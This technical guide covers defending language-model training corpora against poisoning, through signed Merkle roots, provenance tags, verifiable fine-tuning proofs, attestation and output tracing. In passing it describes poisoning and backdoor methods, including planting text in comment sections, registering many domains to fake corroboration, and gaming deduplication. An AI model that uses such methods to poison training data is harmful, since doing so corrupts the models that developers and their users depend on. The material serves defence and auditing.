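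However, a leaf can reveal something about a short or predictable record. If a deleted record contained only a name and a telephone number, someone could hash every possible number with that name until one matched. The program can prevent this by adding a random value to each document before hashing it and deleting that value along with the document. At 16 bytes each, the random values take up 16 GB for the example corpus. As long as they stay secret, they also prevent outsiders from using the leaves to test whether a particular web page is in the corpus.

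Countries may differ on whether a leftover hash still legally counts as personal data. Publishing only the root and keeping the leaves in-house is safer, because staff can then delete the leaves if a court requires it.

### Showing that the model learned from the signed data

A developer could sign one corpus and train on another, so a valid signature on a corpus is not evidence that a particular model was trained on it. An auditor can't verify the training corpus by repeating the training, because the same code and data can produce different parameters each time, and a large run costs too much to repeat.

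*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a prototype that uses the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers. The chip records hashes of the server's software as it starts, then ties the hashes of the training code and data to the hash of the finished model. An auditor who has the data can hash it and compare the result with the recorded hash. The prototype worked only for fine-tuning on public data in Microsoft's cloud, and no outside party had audited it. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they also list detecting poisoned data as an unsolved problem. The second statement is correct, because the chip handles only hashes, which don't show whether the data is poisoned.

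Zero-knowledge proofs do not require trust in a chip maker. With such a proof, a developer can convince an auditor that she performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private data in it. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, apply the idea to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. Their system works as follows:

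1. Before training, the developer publishes the Merkle root of her dataset, a hash of the starting model and a hash of the training rules. Each leaf covers an example and its source and licence.
2. A program selects the examples for each step. It either uses a public random seed, so that the auditor can repeat the selection, or proves that the examples belong to the tree without identifying them.
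3. For each step, the program proves that it computed the change to the parameters correctly from those examples.
4. It combines the proofs of all the steps into one.

The proofs can also enforce limits, such as a maximum share of medical text. On a server with two to four high-end GPUs, each training step took 16.8 seconds to prove with a small set of added parameters and 31.2 seconds with a set twice as large. The final proof was about 4 MB, and a laptop checked it in under 0.2 seconds. Perplexity on test data rose by 2 to 3 per cent because the proofs require simplified arithmetic. One pass over the main set of 200,000 examples, at 64 per step, would need about 3,100 steps, or about 15 hours of proving at the faster rate.

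*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which compares the overhead of many such systems, lists the model size behind these figures as not reported. It gives clearer figures for *VeriLoRA* (2025), which also proves that each step of LoRA fine-tuning followed the declared procedure. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each proof takes 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At those rates, 3,100 steps would take between four and nine days. In tests by Xia and colleagues, a step of the largest model with a 2,048-token input did not fit on a GPU with 40 GB of memory.

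Proofs of this kind start from an existing model and show which examples the developer used to fine-tune it, but not what data it was trained on before that. If someone had poisoned that earlier data, the proof would still be valid.

Proving a full training run of a language model would take far too much computation to be practical, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes per step for a much smaller image model. At 4 million tokens per step, one pass over the example corpus takes about 312,500 steps, so even at 15 minutes each, the proofs would take almost nine years.

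Liang and colleagues instead prove how well a finished model performs. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. The main calculations take 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. An unusually good score on a document suggests that the model has memorised it, but no set of scores can show that the developer trained the model only on the signed corpus.

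An auditor of a large training run therefore has to rely on weaker evidence. The loading program can record the corpus root and the result of every hash check, and the developer can sign that record together with the hash of the finished model. If the job runs on hardware that supports attestation, the auditor can also confirm that the approved loading program was running. Xia and colleagues mention that an auditor could instead repeat parts of the training from saved checkpoints. This takes less computation than a zero-knowledge proof but gives only statistical confidence.

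### What an assessor should ask to see

Much of the evidence comes from asking staff to make the checks fail on a test copy of the corpus.

| Request | Satisfactory result |
|---|---|
| Show the signed statement for the current version | It names the corpus, version, root and number of documents, and the signature is valid under a public key that the assessor obtained separately |
| Produce an inclusion proof for a document that the assessor picks | About 30 hashes lead from the document to the signed root |
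| Change one label in a shard and start a training job | The job stops before it trains on that shard, and a named person receives the alert |
| Load last year's version with its valid signature | The job refuses it |
| Find the current root in the log, using a copy of the log that the owner does not control | The entry exists, and its date fits the owner's account |
| Explain every changed document in one recent revision | The list of changed leaves matches the written request, and two people signed |
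| Sign a test statement with Ana's key at an unusual hour | Ana notices the new log entry and reports it |
| Show what remains of a deleted document | Only a hash, with no copy of the random value that went into it |
| Show which data went into the latest model | The training record contains the corpus root and the results of the hash checks, and the developer signed it together with the model's hash |

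The assessor should also ask what the owner did to the data before Ana signed it. If the owner only hashed it, the signature protects whatever the crawler collected.

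## Deciding what a provenance tag records and how it is bound to the data

A valid signature does not show which website a document came from, or which scripts altered it before Ana signed it. Provenance tags can supply this history if programs start recording it when the crawler fetches a page. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google tracks its models and datasets, and warns that such records are difficult to add to training pipelines later.

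### The fields of a tag

| Field | What staff use it for |
|---|---|
| Source address | Finding every document from a site that turns out to be compromised |
| Collection time | Checking whether the crawler fetched a page before, during or after the compromise |
| Collector | Finding everything that came from one hijacked crawler, careless contractor or dishonest supplier |
| Raw-data hash | Comparing the page as it arrived with an archive's or curator's copy |
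| Licence | Removing documents that the owner may not use |
| Processing steps | Finding documents that a faulty or malicious script altered |
| Human or synthetic origin | Tracing text that came from a model which turns out to be poisoned |
| Approver | Finding out who accepted the document, and after which checks |

The time should come from the collector's clock, because the author of a page can put any date on it. If the address redirects, the tag should record both addresses. The origin field is the least reliable, since no program can dependably tell human writing from a model's, so the entry should often be "unknown". A tag for web data should also state which part of the page the text came from, because strangers can plant text in comment sections.

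Here is a complete tag for one article from the Portuguese newspaper in the earlier example, with the hashes shortened:

```
document        shard 17, number 104233
source address  jornal.example/economia/48213
page part       main article
collected       2026-02-03 09:14:27 UTC
collector       crawler 04, software version 3.2.1
raw hash        7be1...04c9
licence         none stated on the page
origin          human, according to the publisher; machine translation
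step 1          extract-text 2.4      7be1...04c9 -> c05a...91d2
step 2          translate-pt-en 1.1   c05a...91d2 -> 3f88...a76e
text hash       3f88...a76e
approver        Ana, 2026-03-01, after the standard batch checks
```

The raw hash does not match the text in the shard, because two programs have changed the text since it arrived. The hashes in the processing steps connect the two versions. If the owner kept the raw page, staff can run the extraction program again and check whether the output's hash is c05a...91d2. Rerunning the second step may not reproduce its hash, because a translation model doesn't always produce the same words twice. The translation model is also a possible source of poison, which is a good reason to record its version.

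With full-length hashes, this tag takes up about 850 bytes, so a billion of them would fill 850 GB, or 17 per cent of the corpus size. Most of that is repetition, and the owner can cut it to about 150 bytes per document, or 150 GB in total, by storing the crawler, programs and approver once per batch and each distinct hash once in binary form.

When engineers remove duplicates, they should keep the addresses of all the copies in the provenance tag. NSA and its partners suggest a consensus check for web-crawled data, in which a developer might trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. Developers can't run that check later if the tag lists only the address of the copy they kept.

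### Binding the tag to the document

If the tags sit in a separate file or database, an intruder can make a poisoned forum comment pass as journalism by giving it a newspaper's tag. To prevent this, each tag has to contain its document's hash and carry a signature.

| Tag | What an intruder with write access can do |
|---|---|
| No hash, no signature | Swap tags between documents or edit them |
| Hash only | Change the document and write its new hash into the tag |
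| Signature only | Move a validly signed tag to another document |
| Signature over a tag that contains the hash | Delete the tag, but not edit or move it unnoticed |

With both in place, the loading program hashes the forum comment and finds that the result differs from the text hash in the newspaper's tag. The tag would still match an identical copy of the article from another website. Reusing the tag this way wouldn't help a poisoner, because the text is the same, but it could hide that the owner took the article from a site that doesn't allow copying.

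The loading program should reject any document without a tag, so that no one gains anything by deleting one. The tag has to be stored outside the text it describes, because inserting a hash into a document would change the document's hash.

Ana can bind a billion tags to their documents with one signature on the root of the Merkle tree, if each leaf covers a document's hash together with its tag. Chaudhuri and colleagues discuss a similar structure that would let an auditor detect whether a particular example went into training. At the other extreme, an organisation records only an address for each dataset. In 2024, Google was still weighing options between these extremes, and its provenance records for data did not yet protect the data against tampering.

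Binding a tag to data doesn't make the tag accurate, because an intruder who controls the crawler can write a false address before anyone signs the tag. Google's team therefore considers provenance useful for supply-chain security only if a protected system generates and signs it while doing the work. The team describes three ways to collect these records. Engineers can add logging to the libraries that read and write datasets, though some programs will bypass those libraries. They can search the storage system's logs, which cover every file access but are hard to match to particular datasets. Or they can run each job in a sandbox that blocks any file not on a declared list. The team prefers the sandbox, but it works only if management requires every job to use it.

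### Formats for whole datasets, files and models

An owner who sells or shares data needs tags that other people's software can read. Several standard formats exist, but most describe things much larger than a single web page.

| Format | What it describes | Gaps for security purposes |
|---|---|---|
| OASIS Data Provenance Metadata 1.0 (draft, May 2026) | A dataset | The published summary of its baseline fields lists no hash or approver |
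| Croissant 1.1 (January 2026) | A dataset and its files, fields and single values | Provenance and hashes are optional, and the required fields include no signature |
| C2PA Content Credentials 2.3 (January 2026) | One picture, recording or document | Nothing about how a crawler later collected the file |
| SPDX, dataset profile | A dataset as a component of a product | Separate tags for a billion records would be impractical |
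| CycloneDX | A model and the datasets behind it | The same |

The OASIS draft originated in business data. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 19 members of the Data & Trust Alliance, including Mastercard, Pfizer and Walmart, wrote the first version, published in July 2024. The standards body OASIS then took it over. OASIS Open's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened the draft to public comment until 12 June 2026. *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, a talk by committee co-chair Bobbit, lists eight areas the metadata covers: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. These would help a purchasing department decide whether to buy a dataset, but they are less useful to an investigator who has to identify the exact bytes the seller delivered.

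Croissant is more detailed. It is a text file that accompanies a dataset. MLCommons, the industry consortium that maintains the format, designed it so that training software could load the data automatically. Version 1.1 added provenance, using the vocabulary of an older web standard, W3C's *PROV-DM*, to describe the people, institutions, entities and activities involved in producing a piece of data. A publisher can record which crawl a file came from or which annotator assigned each label. After an attack like the one on the truck recordings, staff could use these entries to pull out every label from one contractor.

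However, a valid Croissant file can leave all of this out. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires a name, description, licence, web page, creator, publication date and list of files, but only recommends provenance. It strongly recommends SHA-256 hashes for datasets with version numbers, but advises against them for files that are still changing, because every update would cause errors. Until the publisher stops updating such a file and adds a hash, an intruder could alter it without causing a mismatch.

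These fields are also easy to fill in incorrectly. The specification's opening example gives two values labelled SHA-256 that are 32 digits long instead of 64. A program that checked the files' actual SHA-256 hashes against these values would reject both files.

MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets carry Croissant metadata, but this figure does not show how many have provenance records, which version 1.1 had only just introduced. The announcement lists Common Crawl both as an adopter of version 1.1 and among the providers whose data people would like to see covered, so it is unclear how much of Common Crawl the metadata describes. Croissant files can also include terms of use, such as "non-commercial use". Although MLCommons calls the format "an active enforcer of data governance", these terms have an effect only if the software that loads the data reads them and blocks forbidden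 uses.

SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for bills of materials, which list a product's components so that users can check whether a flawed component affects them. Since version 3.0 (2024), SPDX has had a dataset profile with fields for how the publisher collected and prepared the data, its known biases, and any sensitive personal information. CycloneDX has been able to list a model's datasets since version 1.5 (2023). Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that a bill of materials shows what is in a product, while signed provenance also shows how it was made. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, its owner can search the bills of materials to find every model trained on it.

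The example corpus needs more than one format. The owner could keep her own compact tags for the documents, publish a Croissant file for the whole corpus, and put the corpus root in each model's bill of materials. If she gives her tag fields the same meanings as the PROV terms, a script can later convert the tags for a buyer.

### Content credentials show origin and edits, not truth

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes the standard for content credentials. A camera or editing program that supports them writes statements about the file, such as when it was made and how it was cropped, and adds a hash of the content. It signs the statements and the hash with a key tied to an X.509 certificate, the kind that websites use. C2PA (2025) says it chose existing technologies like these to make adoption easier. According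 to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, each later change adds to the file's history without replacing it.

C2PA announced that version 2.3 of the standard, which its *Content Credentials* (2026) dates to 5 January 2026, extends the credentials to plain text documents. This makes it more relevant to language models than earlier versions.

A program that checks a credential doesn't check the content against outside facts. If someone photographs a forged letter, the camera still gives the photograph a valid signature. An attacker could also publish an article containing the ordinary-looking technical prose that Hu and colleagues used as poison, and sign it with his own valid certificate. The credential would correctly show where the article came from and that he never edited it.

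Credentials are still useful after someone discovers the attack, because staff can search for everything else signed with the same key. They are less useful for detecting poisoned data beforehand, because adoption is voluntary and a missing credential is therefore no cause for suspicion.

Curation also breaks credentials, because resizing a picture or extracting the text of a document changes the content, so the hash in the credential no longer matches. The owner should therefore check credentials when files arrive and record the signer and the result of the check in the provenance tag.

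### Atlas, a signed record for every processing stage

A credential for a web page says nothing about what the owner's scripts did to it afterwards. In February 2025, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, proposed a system that covers the later stages, from data preparation to the deployed model. They work at Intel, and their prototype uses Intel's confidential-computing hardware. It works as follows:

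1. Before a stage begins, a monitoring program hashes every input, such as a dataset or a model. It also checks that the hardware and software are the expected ones.
2. The stage runs in a protected area of the processor's memory, while the program records what happens to the data.
3. At the end, the program hashes the outputs and writes a record of the inputs, outputs, operations and system. It signs the record with a key generated inside the protected area.
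4. The record also contains the hash of the previous record for each input, so the records form a chain back to the first stage.
5. The program sends the record to an append-only log, which the prototype builds on Sigstore's.
6. Before the next stage uses the output, a verification service checks the signatures and hashes, then the recorded operations, and finally as much of the chain as the owner's policy demands.

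In the example corpus, the extraction program could be one stage and the language filter the next. If Ben replaces the filter with a version that keeps 300 documents it should have dropped, the check before the following stage fails because the altered filter has a different hash from the approved one. The check also fails if he skips the filter, because its record is missing from the chain.

Atlas compares hashes with "golden values", which are known good hashes that must be set in advance. Staff can record a program's golden value when they approve the program. Nobody knows the correct hash for the output of a new crawl beforehand, so the service can confirm only that the approved program ran on the approved input.

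The prototype slowed training by less than 8 per cent, so a 24-hour job would take at most about 26 hours. Most of the extra time went into writing the records. Caching and parallel checks cut verification time by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues call these tests preliminary. The tests cover only the fine-tuning of two fairly small language models, one of them on ordinary processors. The researchers leave training across many protected machines to future work and describe attestation on GPUs as a remaining difficulty. The 8 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how much the system would slow a large training run or the curation of 5 TB of web text.

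Atlas is meant to protect against dishonest cloud providers, hosting sites and producers of data or models. It assumes that the operators of the log and the verification service can be trusted, as can the users of the finished model, that the hardware has no known flaws, and that everyone manages their keys well. It does not cover physical attacks on servers, so an attacker who stole an attestation key that way could sign convincing records for processing that never took place in a protected area.

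For convenience, the prototype also runs the verification service inside the monitoring program, on the system it is supposed to check. A real deployment should run the service on a separate machine under different administrators.

The chain begins with the first input that Atlas records. Spoczynski and colleagues say the records can expose producers who hide or misstate what they used, but the records do not show extra data that a producer mixes in before the first stage.

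An owner without this hardware could start with in-toto, an older open-source framework for software. Spoczynski and colleagues consider it suitable for such rules. It checks signed records to confirm that the expected people carried out the steps in the right order. Without a protected area, the owner has to trust the machine that produced each record.

### What a supplier can certify

When a company buys a dataset, its own records begin on the day of delivery, so it depends on the supplier for the data's earlier history. In its 2025 sheet, NSA advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that the supplier's systems are free from "known compromised data". It gives the same advice for buying finished models, whose training data the customer usually never sees.

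The word "known" limits this promise. The supplier can keep it by comparing the dataset with whatever lists of bad domains, files and hashes it has. There seems to be no public register of poisoned documents comparable to those for software vulnerabilities, so two suppliers may check against very different lists. A supplier that has never looked for poison may not know of any, and can then sign truthfully.

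The sheet's guidance for curators goes further. They should be able to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material when they publish it. Nobody can honestly certify this for a large web crawl without heavy qualification, if only because so many web pages contain mistakes.

Supporting even a limited promise about poisoning would take a huge amount of reading. To be 95 per cent sure that a corpus the size of the example contains fewer than 250 poisoned documents, a supplier's reviewers would have to read about 11.9 million random documents and find none poisoned. At one second per document, this would take one person 138 days without a break, assuming reviewers recognise every poisoned document they read.

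A certificate does establish who made a claim, about which data and on what date. This gives the buyer someone to hold responsible and perhaps a claim for damages, and it may lead a careless supplier to run checks that it would otherwise have skipped. To get the most from it, the buyer should ask for:

- The hash or Merkle root of the delivered version, so that the supplier cannot later say that the certificate was for different data.
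- The lists that the supplier checked against, with their dates.
- The filtering methods and test results, which the agencies would also like suppliers to provide. One useful test is to plant known poison in a copy of the data and count how much of it the filters catch.
- The sources that the certificate covers. A supplier who bought half the data from someone else may be certifying only its own half.
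- A duty to notify the buyer if the supplier learns of a problem later. Otherwise, a certificate from March says nothing about poison that somebody discovers in June.

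## Keeping provenance tags accurate across a web-scale corpus

The newspaper article in the last example passed through two programs, and each recorded what it did. A production pipeline has more steps, and engineers write most of its software to produce good training text quickly. This software drops provenance tags unless someone sets it to keep them.

### From web page to training sequence

Suppose three other newspapers ran the same article. The table follows it from the crawler to the moment the model reads it.

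| Step | What happens to the article and its tag | What to store |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | The crawler saves the page and starts the tag | Address, time, crawler version, hash of the raw page |
| Text extraction | The text no longer matches the raw hash | Program version, page part, hash of the text |
| Filtering | The article passes, but most other pages disappear with their tags | Filter version and scores; an ID and a reason for each deleted page |
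| Deduplication | One copy stays and three go | The source of every copy |
| Mixing | The article goes into one or more mixes, perhaps several times | The mixes and the number of repeats |
| Tokenising | The text becomes a list of numbers with no room for a tag | Tokeniser version, document ID and start position |
| Packing | The end of a training sequence may cut the article in two | The order of documents, or the random seed and software that produce it |

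A record of deleted pages is easy to forget, but it is needed to compare a filter's input with its output, and that comparison reveals changes an insider made during curation. If the filters delete nine pages for every one they keep, storing an 8-byte ID and a 1-byte reason for each deletion takes 81 GB for a final corpus of one billion pages.

Recording scores in provenance tags is useful because engineers adjust the thresholds. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a pipeline for more than 1,000 languages that keeps a page only if a language detector's confidence meets a threshold, which ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 depending on the language. If the tag includes the score, staff who later doubt a threshold can find the borderline documents without running the detector again.

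Mixing determines how often the model reads a document. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit, trained a family of open models on three mixes in turn. The first has 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. The second has 100 billion tokens and combines the best of that data with exercises in mathematics, programming and other tasks. The third adds long documents. An article can therefore appear in both the first and second mixes, and staff who have to remove it must find both copies.

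Tokenising and packing turn the documents into fixed-length sequences, which are 8,192 tokens long in the first two Olmo 3 stages. The example corpus would fill about 153 million of these, with six or seven documents in each. An index with an 8-byte ID and an 8-byte start position for each document takes up 16 GB. If the model's error jumps at step 70,000, an engineer can use the index to list the roughly 3,200 documents in that step, out of a billion in the corpus, and look up their tags.

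### What audits of public datasets found

Public datasets lose a lot of provenance information when nobody is required to keep it. The best measurements are of licences, because an auditor can compare the licence listed on a hosting site with the one the dataset's creator chose.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023), the first audit by the volunteer research group of the same name, examined 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 popular collections. On GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, between 69 and 72 per cent of the datasets had no stated licence. The auditors searched papers and repositories by hand and reduced this share to about 30 per cent.

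They also reported that 66 per cent of the licences on Hugging Face were in a different category of permitted use from the one they had identified. By the counts in their table, about three quarters of these mismatches were datasets with no licence on the site but one elsewhere. Outright contradictions were rarer. For 122 datasets, or 6.6 per cent, Hugging Face showed a licence for commercial use where the creator had limited the data to non-commercial or academic use. The paper's higher figure for labels that were too permissive, 27 per cent, includes cases where either the site or the auditors had no licence to compare. Errors often arose because uploaders mistook the licence of the accompanying code for that of the data.

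Sources were harder to recover than licences. The volunteers went through about 500 papers to find where the texts came from, because repeated repackaging had often hidden their origin. For 7 per cent of the datasets, they could record the source only as an undisclosed part of the web.

These figures are now three years old, and the later audits do not repeat the same measurement. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, extended the audit to 3,916 datasets, 3,717 of them text, and found no licence documentation for 19 per cent of the text datasets. The lower share may not mean that documentation improved, because the sample was different and twice as large. They also found that datasets' licences were inconsistent with their sources' terms for 79 per cent of the text, measured in tokens. Many of these conflicts arose because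 a commercial model had generated the text and its owner's terms forbid using the output to build competing models. Whether such terms bind third parties is an open legal question.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced permissively licensed datasets into models and then into applications. Permissive licences allow almost any use if the user passes on the licence text and copyright notice, but 96.5 per cent of the datasets lacked the licence text. Even when a dataset had the proper notices, only 27.6 per cent of the models trained on it kept them, and only 5.8 per cent of applications kept their models' notices.

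*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026) traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. In 62.3 per cent of them, at least one link had no declared licence. In 88.8 per cent of the chains whose dataset had no licence, the model had one, although nobody had granted the rights it implied. For example, 1,656 applications use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model with a permissive licence, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence.

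The July audit suggests that repairs should start with a few widely used datasets, since correcting them would help many users. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5 per cent of the cases in which a model gained a licence that its dataset lacked. The audit covers only models that declare their training data, which make up 7.1 per cent of those on Hugging Face.

None of these audits checked collection times or hashes. Only security investigators read those fields, so they probably go missing at least as often as licences, which company lawyers care about.

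### What the tags cost to store

A 500-byte tag on each document in the example corpus takes up 500 GB in total, a tenth of the size of the text. That much extra disk space is manageable, but every program that reads the documents has to pass the tags along with them, and engineers will be tempted to drop the tags.

An alternative that takes less storage is to give each document an 8-byte pointer to a row in a shared table of sources. For one billion documents, the pointers take up 8 GB. If the documents come from 20 million websites and each row is 500 bytes, the table adds 10 GB.

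Pointers save space because documents share a row, so they can't record anything that differs between documents in the same row. With one row per website, the lost details include the page's exact address, the collection time, the part of the page and the raw hash. Suppose intruders controlled the newspaper's website from 3 to 10 February, and the corpus has 40,000 of its articles, 800 of them collected that week. Staff could use the collection times in full tags to remove only those 800, but with pointers alone they would have to remove all 40,000 or guess which ones to remove.

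A few more bytes recover the most useful details:

| Stored for each document | Size without the table | What staff can select |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer | 8 GB | All documents from a website |
| Pointer, 4-byte time, 1-byte page part | 13 GB | Its comments from a particular week |
| The same with a 32-byte raw hash | 45 GB | The same, and compare each page with an archive's copy |
| Full 500-byte tag | 500 GB | Any single page by its address |

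The second row is probably the best option for an owner who cannot keep full tags. With 5 GB, the owner can isolate comment sections and short periods of compromise, which are two of the main ways poisoned data gets in.

Shared source tables also give intruders a new target, because editing one row changes the apparent origin of every document that points to it. The text and pointers stay the same, so if the leaves of Ana's Merkle tree cover only those, her signature remains valid. She should therefore add the source table's hash to the statement she signs.

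### Deduplication and the advice to trust repeated content

NSA and its partners consider lists of trusted domains ad hoc and insufficient. For crawled data, they suggest a consensus check, which would force an attacker to poison many websites instead of one. But developers normally remove repeated text before training. The pipeline in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), for example, keeps one randomly chosen document from each cluster of near-duplicates. After deduplication, an article that four newspapers published appears to come from only one.

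A provenance tag needs to record more than the number of copies. *FineWeb2* stores the size of each duplicate cluster, but a size of 50 could mean 50 newspapers that published the same text or 50 web addresses for one page. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports many cases of the second kind, in which the addresses differed only in the parameters at the end.

To apply the agencies' advice, the owner has to save a list of sources before deleting duplicates. The software behind *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, allows this because it can label each duplicate with its cluster instead of deleting it. For each copy, the owner needs an 8-byte pointer to the website, a 4-byte time and a 1-byte flag for whether its text exactly matches the copy that stays. With an average of four copies per document, the lists take up 52 GB. Lists for very large clusters need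 a cap. The largest clusters in RefinedWeb each span hundreds of thousands of pages, and a list for 300,000 copies would take up 3.9 MB, almost 800 times the size of an average document.

Without the note about exact matches, an attacker could make an altered article look widely corroborated. Deduplication programs usually look for near-duplicates with MinHash, which tolerates small differences. Suppose 40 newspapers print an agency's report on a software fault, and an attacker publishes a copy with one sentence changed to recommend a download from his own site. The program puts all 41 copies in one cluster and has a 1 in 41 chance of keeping the attacker's, which would then appear to have the support of 40 newspapers. A cluster can also contain two documents that don't resemble each other, because each resembles a third. For both reasons, only copies with the same text should count as agreement.

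Even identical text on many sites may come from one actor. In one RefinedWeb cluster, the same notice about merchandise for sports events appeared on more than 80 domains. An attacker who registers 50 domains at $10 a year each pays $500 to make a text look widely accepted. Using comment sections may cost even less. Graf and colleagues estimated that roughly one in 25 attempts on pages with comments succeeds. At that rate, a program would need about 1,250 attempts to place the same comment on 50 pages, if moderators did not notice the repetition.

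Repeated documents do not tend to be better in general, either. FineWeb2's quality filters removed a higher than usual share of both the documents that appeared only once and those that appeared most often. *Zyda-2* (2024) reports a cluster of nearly a million documents, apparently advertisements, that had passed another corpus's quality filter. These filters measure style and usefulness for training, so their results are only indirect evidence of whether a document is poisoned.

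Some pipelines give duplicated text extra weight. FineWeb2 repeats a document up to ten times if it comes from a cluster of duplicates whose size is among those that pass its filters most often. This improved the models trained on it, but an attacker who learned those sizes could post a text on the right number of pages and have it repeated ten times. The attacker's gain is uncertain, because repeating one document ten times may teach a model less than ten different documents would.

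The advice is therefore sound only if the owner counts independent sources. She can start by counting each registered domain once, then merge domains that share an owner, server or advertising account. Collection times also help, because 50 unrelated sites rarely publish the same text within an hour unless they all took it from a news agency, which also counts as a single source. An attacker who hides common ownership well will still evade these checks.

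A strict rule would also remove most original writing from the corpus. If 700 million of the billion documents exist on only one site, requiring several sources would delete 70 per cent of the corpus. The agencies' example is a picture with its caption, where repetition is more common. For text, the number of sources is more useful as one reason among several to look at a document, especially one that tells readers to run a command or download a file.

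Deduplication affects removals as well. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that splitting a 70 TB collection into 100 parts and deduplicating each separately leaves many duplicates in place. Identical articles can then survive under different tags. If staff delete everything from a hacked newspaper, a copy from a site that republishes its articles remains, so they should search by text hash as well as by source.

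### Missing, false and guessed entries

A crawled page has no curator to notice a malicious edit and no approved version to check its hash against. According to NSA's sheet, web pages change so much between visits that a large change is not a warning sign. The crawler's own record is often the only evidence of what the page contained. The corpus owner can strengthen that evidence by finding the page in an independent archive and comparing the extracted text. Raw hashes will rarely match, because many pages contain a changing date or advertisement. If the two texts agree, the site probably did not serve the owner's crawler different content, though both copies could still be poisoned.

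Many social platforms re-encode uploaded pictures and videos and discard the embedded metadata, including content credentials, so these files often reach the corpus with incomplete provenance. The agencies suggest filling such gaps from reference data or trusted third parties. Akgül and colleagues mention that language models can help infer missing provenance, but warn that they may invent it. Either way, the tag should mark the entry as inferred. Otherwise, a guess that a picture came from a news agency will later look like something the crawler recorded.

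Sources can also supply false information. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the MIT licence, although the rights holders had granted no such permission. Errors like this can be expensive. Jewitt and colleagues recount a case in which a US court held that training on pirated books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping the pirated copies was not, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

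It helps to separate what the crawler records directly (the address, the time and the bytes received) from unverified claims on the page about its author, publication date, licence and perhaps human authorship. A program can check some of these claims for consistency before training, which the agencies also recommend. For example, it can flag a publication date later than the collection date, or a dataset whose licence is more permissive than that of its source dataset. These checks will miss carefully falsified metadata, but they may catch a bulk upload with invented metadata.

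### Text that another model wrote

When a model generates training text, the source is the model together with its instructions. Datasets often record this badly. In the 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, the most common generator, used for 15 per cent of the synthetic datasets, was listed as "ChatGPT, version unspecified". If one version turns out to have a fault or a backdoor, the owner of such a dataset can't tell whether the dataset is affected. The problem is growing as synthetic text becomes more common. Among the text datasets in the audit, the amount of synthetic text was less than 0.1 per cent of the amount from online encyclopedias in 2020 and 10 per cent of it in 2024.

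A useful tag for a synthetic document contains the exact model version, the date, the prompt, the settings and the ID of any document the model worked from. The date matters because a provider may change a hosted model without changing its name. Graf and colleagues found that a planted claim can survive when a model rephrases a web page, so the tag needs the page's ID as well as the model's name to show where the claim came from.

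This takes little storage if the prompts follow templates. Suppose 100 million documents in the example corpus are rephrased web pages. Storing an 8-byte ID for the original page, 2 bytes for the template and 2 bytes for the model version and settings with each document would take 1.2 GB in all. If a newspaper demands the removal of an article, staff can use the page ID to find the rephrased versions too.

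Few developers declare what they trained their models on, so the owner can record which model wrote a text but usually not which documents that model was trained on.

### Tracing an output back to its source

Sometimes the investigation starts from the finished model. It has said something strange, and staff want to know which documents taught it to. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool from Ai2 that searches for a model's words in its training data. It works as follows:

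1. Before anyone asks a question, software sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, like an index of all possible phrases.
2. For each point in the model's answer, the tool looks up the longest passage that also occurs word for word in the data. It discards passages that lie inside longer ones.
3. It keeps the longest and most unusual passages, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
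4. It fetches up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how closely they match the topic of the conversation.

For one of Ai2's models, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. In a test on 98 conversations, the search took 4.46 seconds on average for answers of about 458 tokens. The index is stored on 40 TB of fast disks. At the same ratio, the example corpus would need about 11 TB, twice the size of the text. The tool can also show users the original address of most web documents, but only because the pipeline kept it.

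A match does not prove that the document influenced the model. Suppose the model writes that Seattle built the Space Needle for the 1962 World's Fair. The tool may show ten pages with those words, but the model could have learned the fact from hundreds of others that phrase it differently. Deleting the ten would probably change nothing. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it. To establish influence, a developer would have to retrain the model without the documents and see whether its behaviour changed. Influence functions estimate this effect without retraining, but Liu and colleagues consider them to require too much computation for trillions of tokens.

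Matching can also miss documents that influenced a model, because the output may not repeat their text. The gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues makes a model produce random tokens, which need not occur anywhere in the data. Small changes to the text also prevent exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports preliminary tests on code with changed variable names. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did, because each new name breaks the match.

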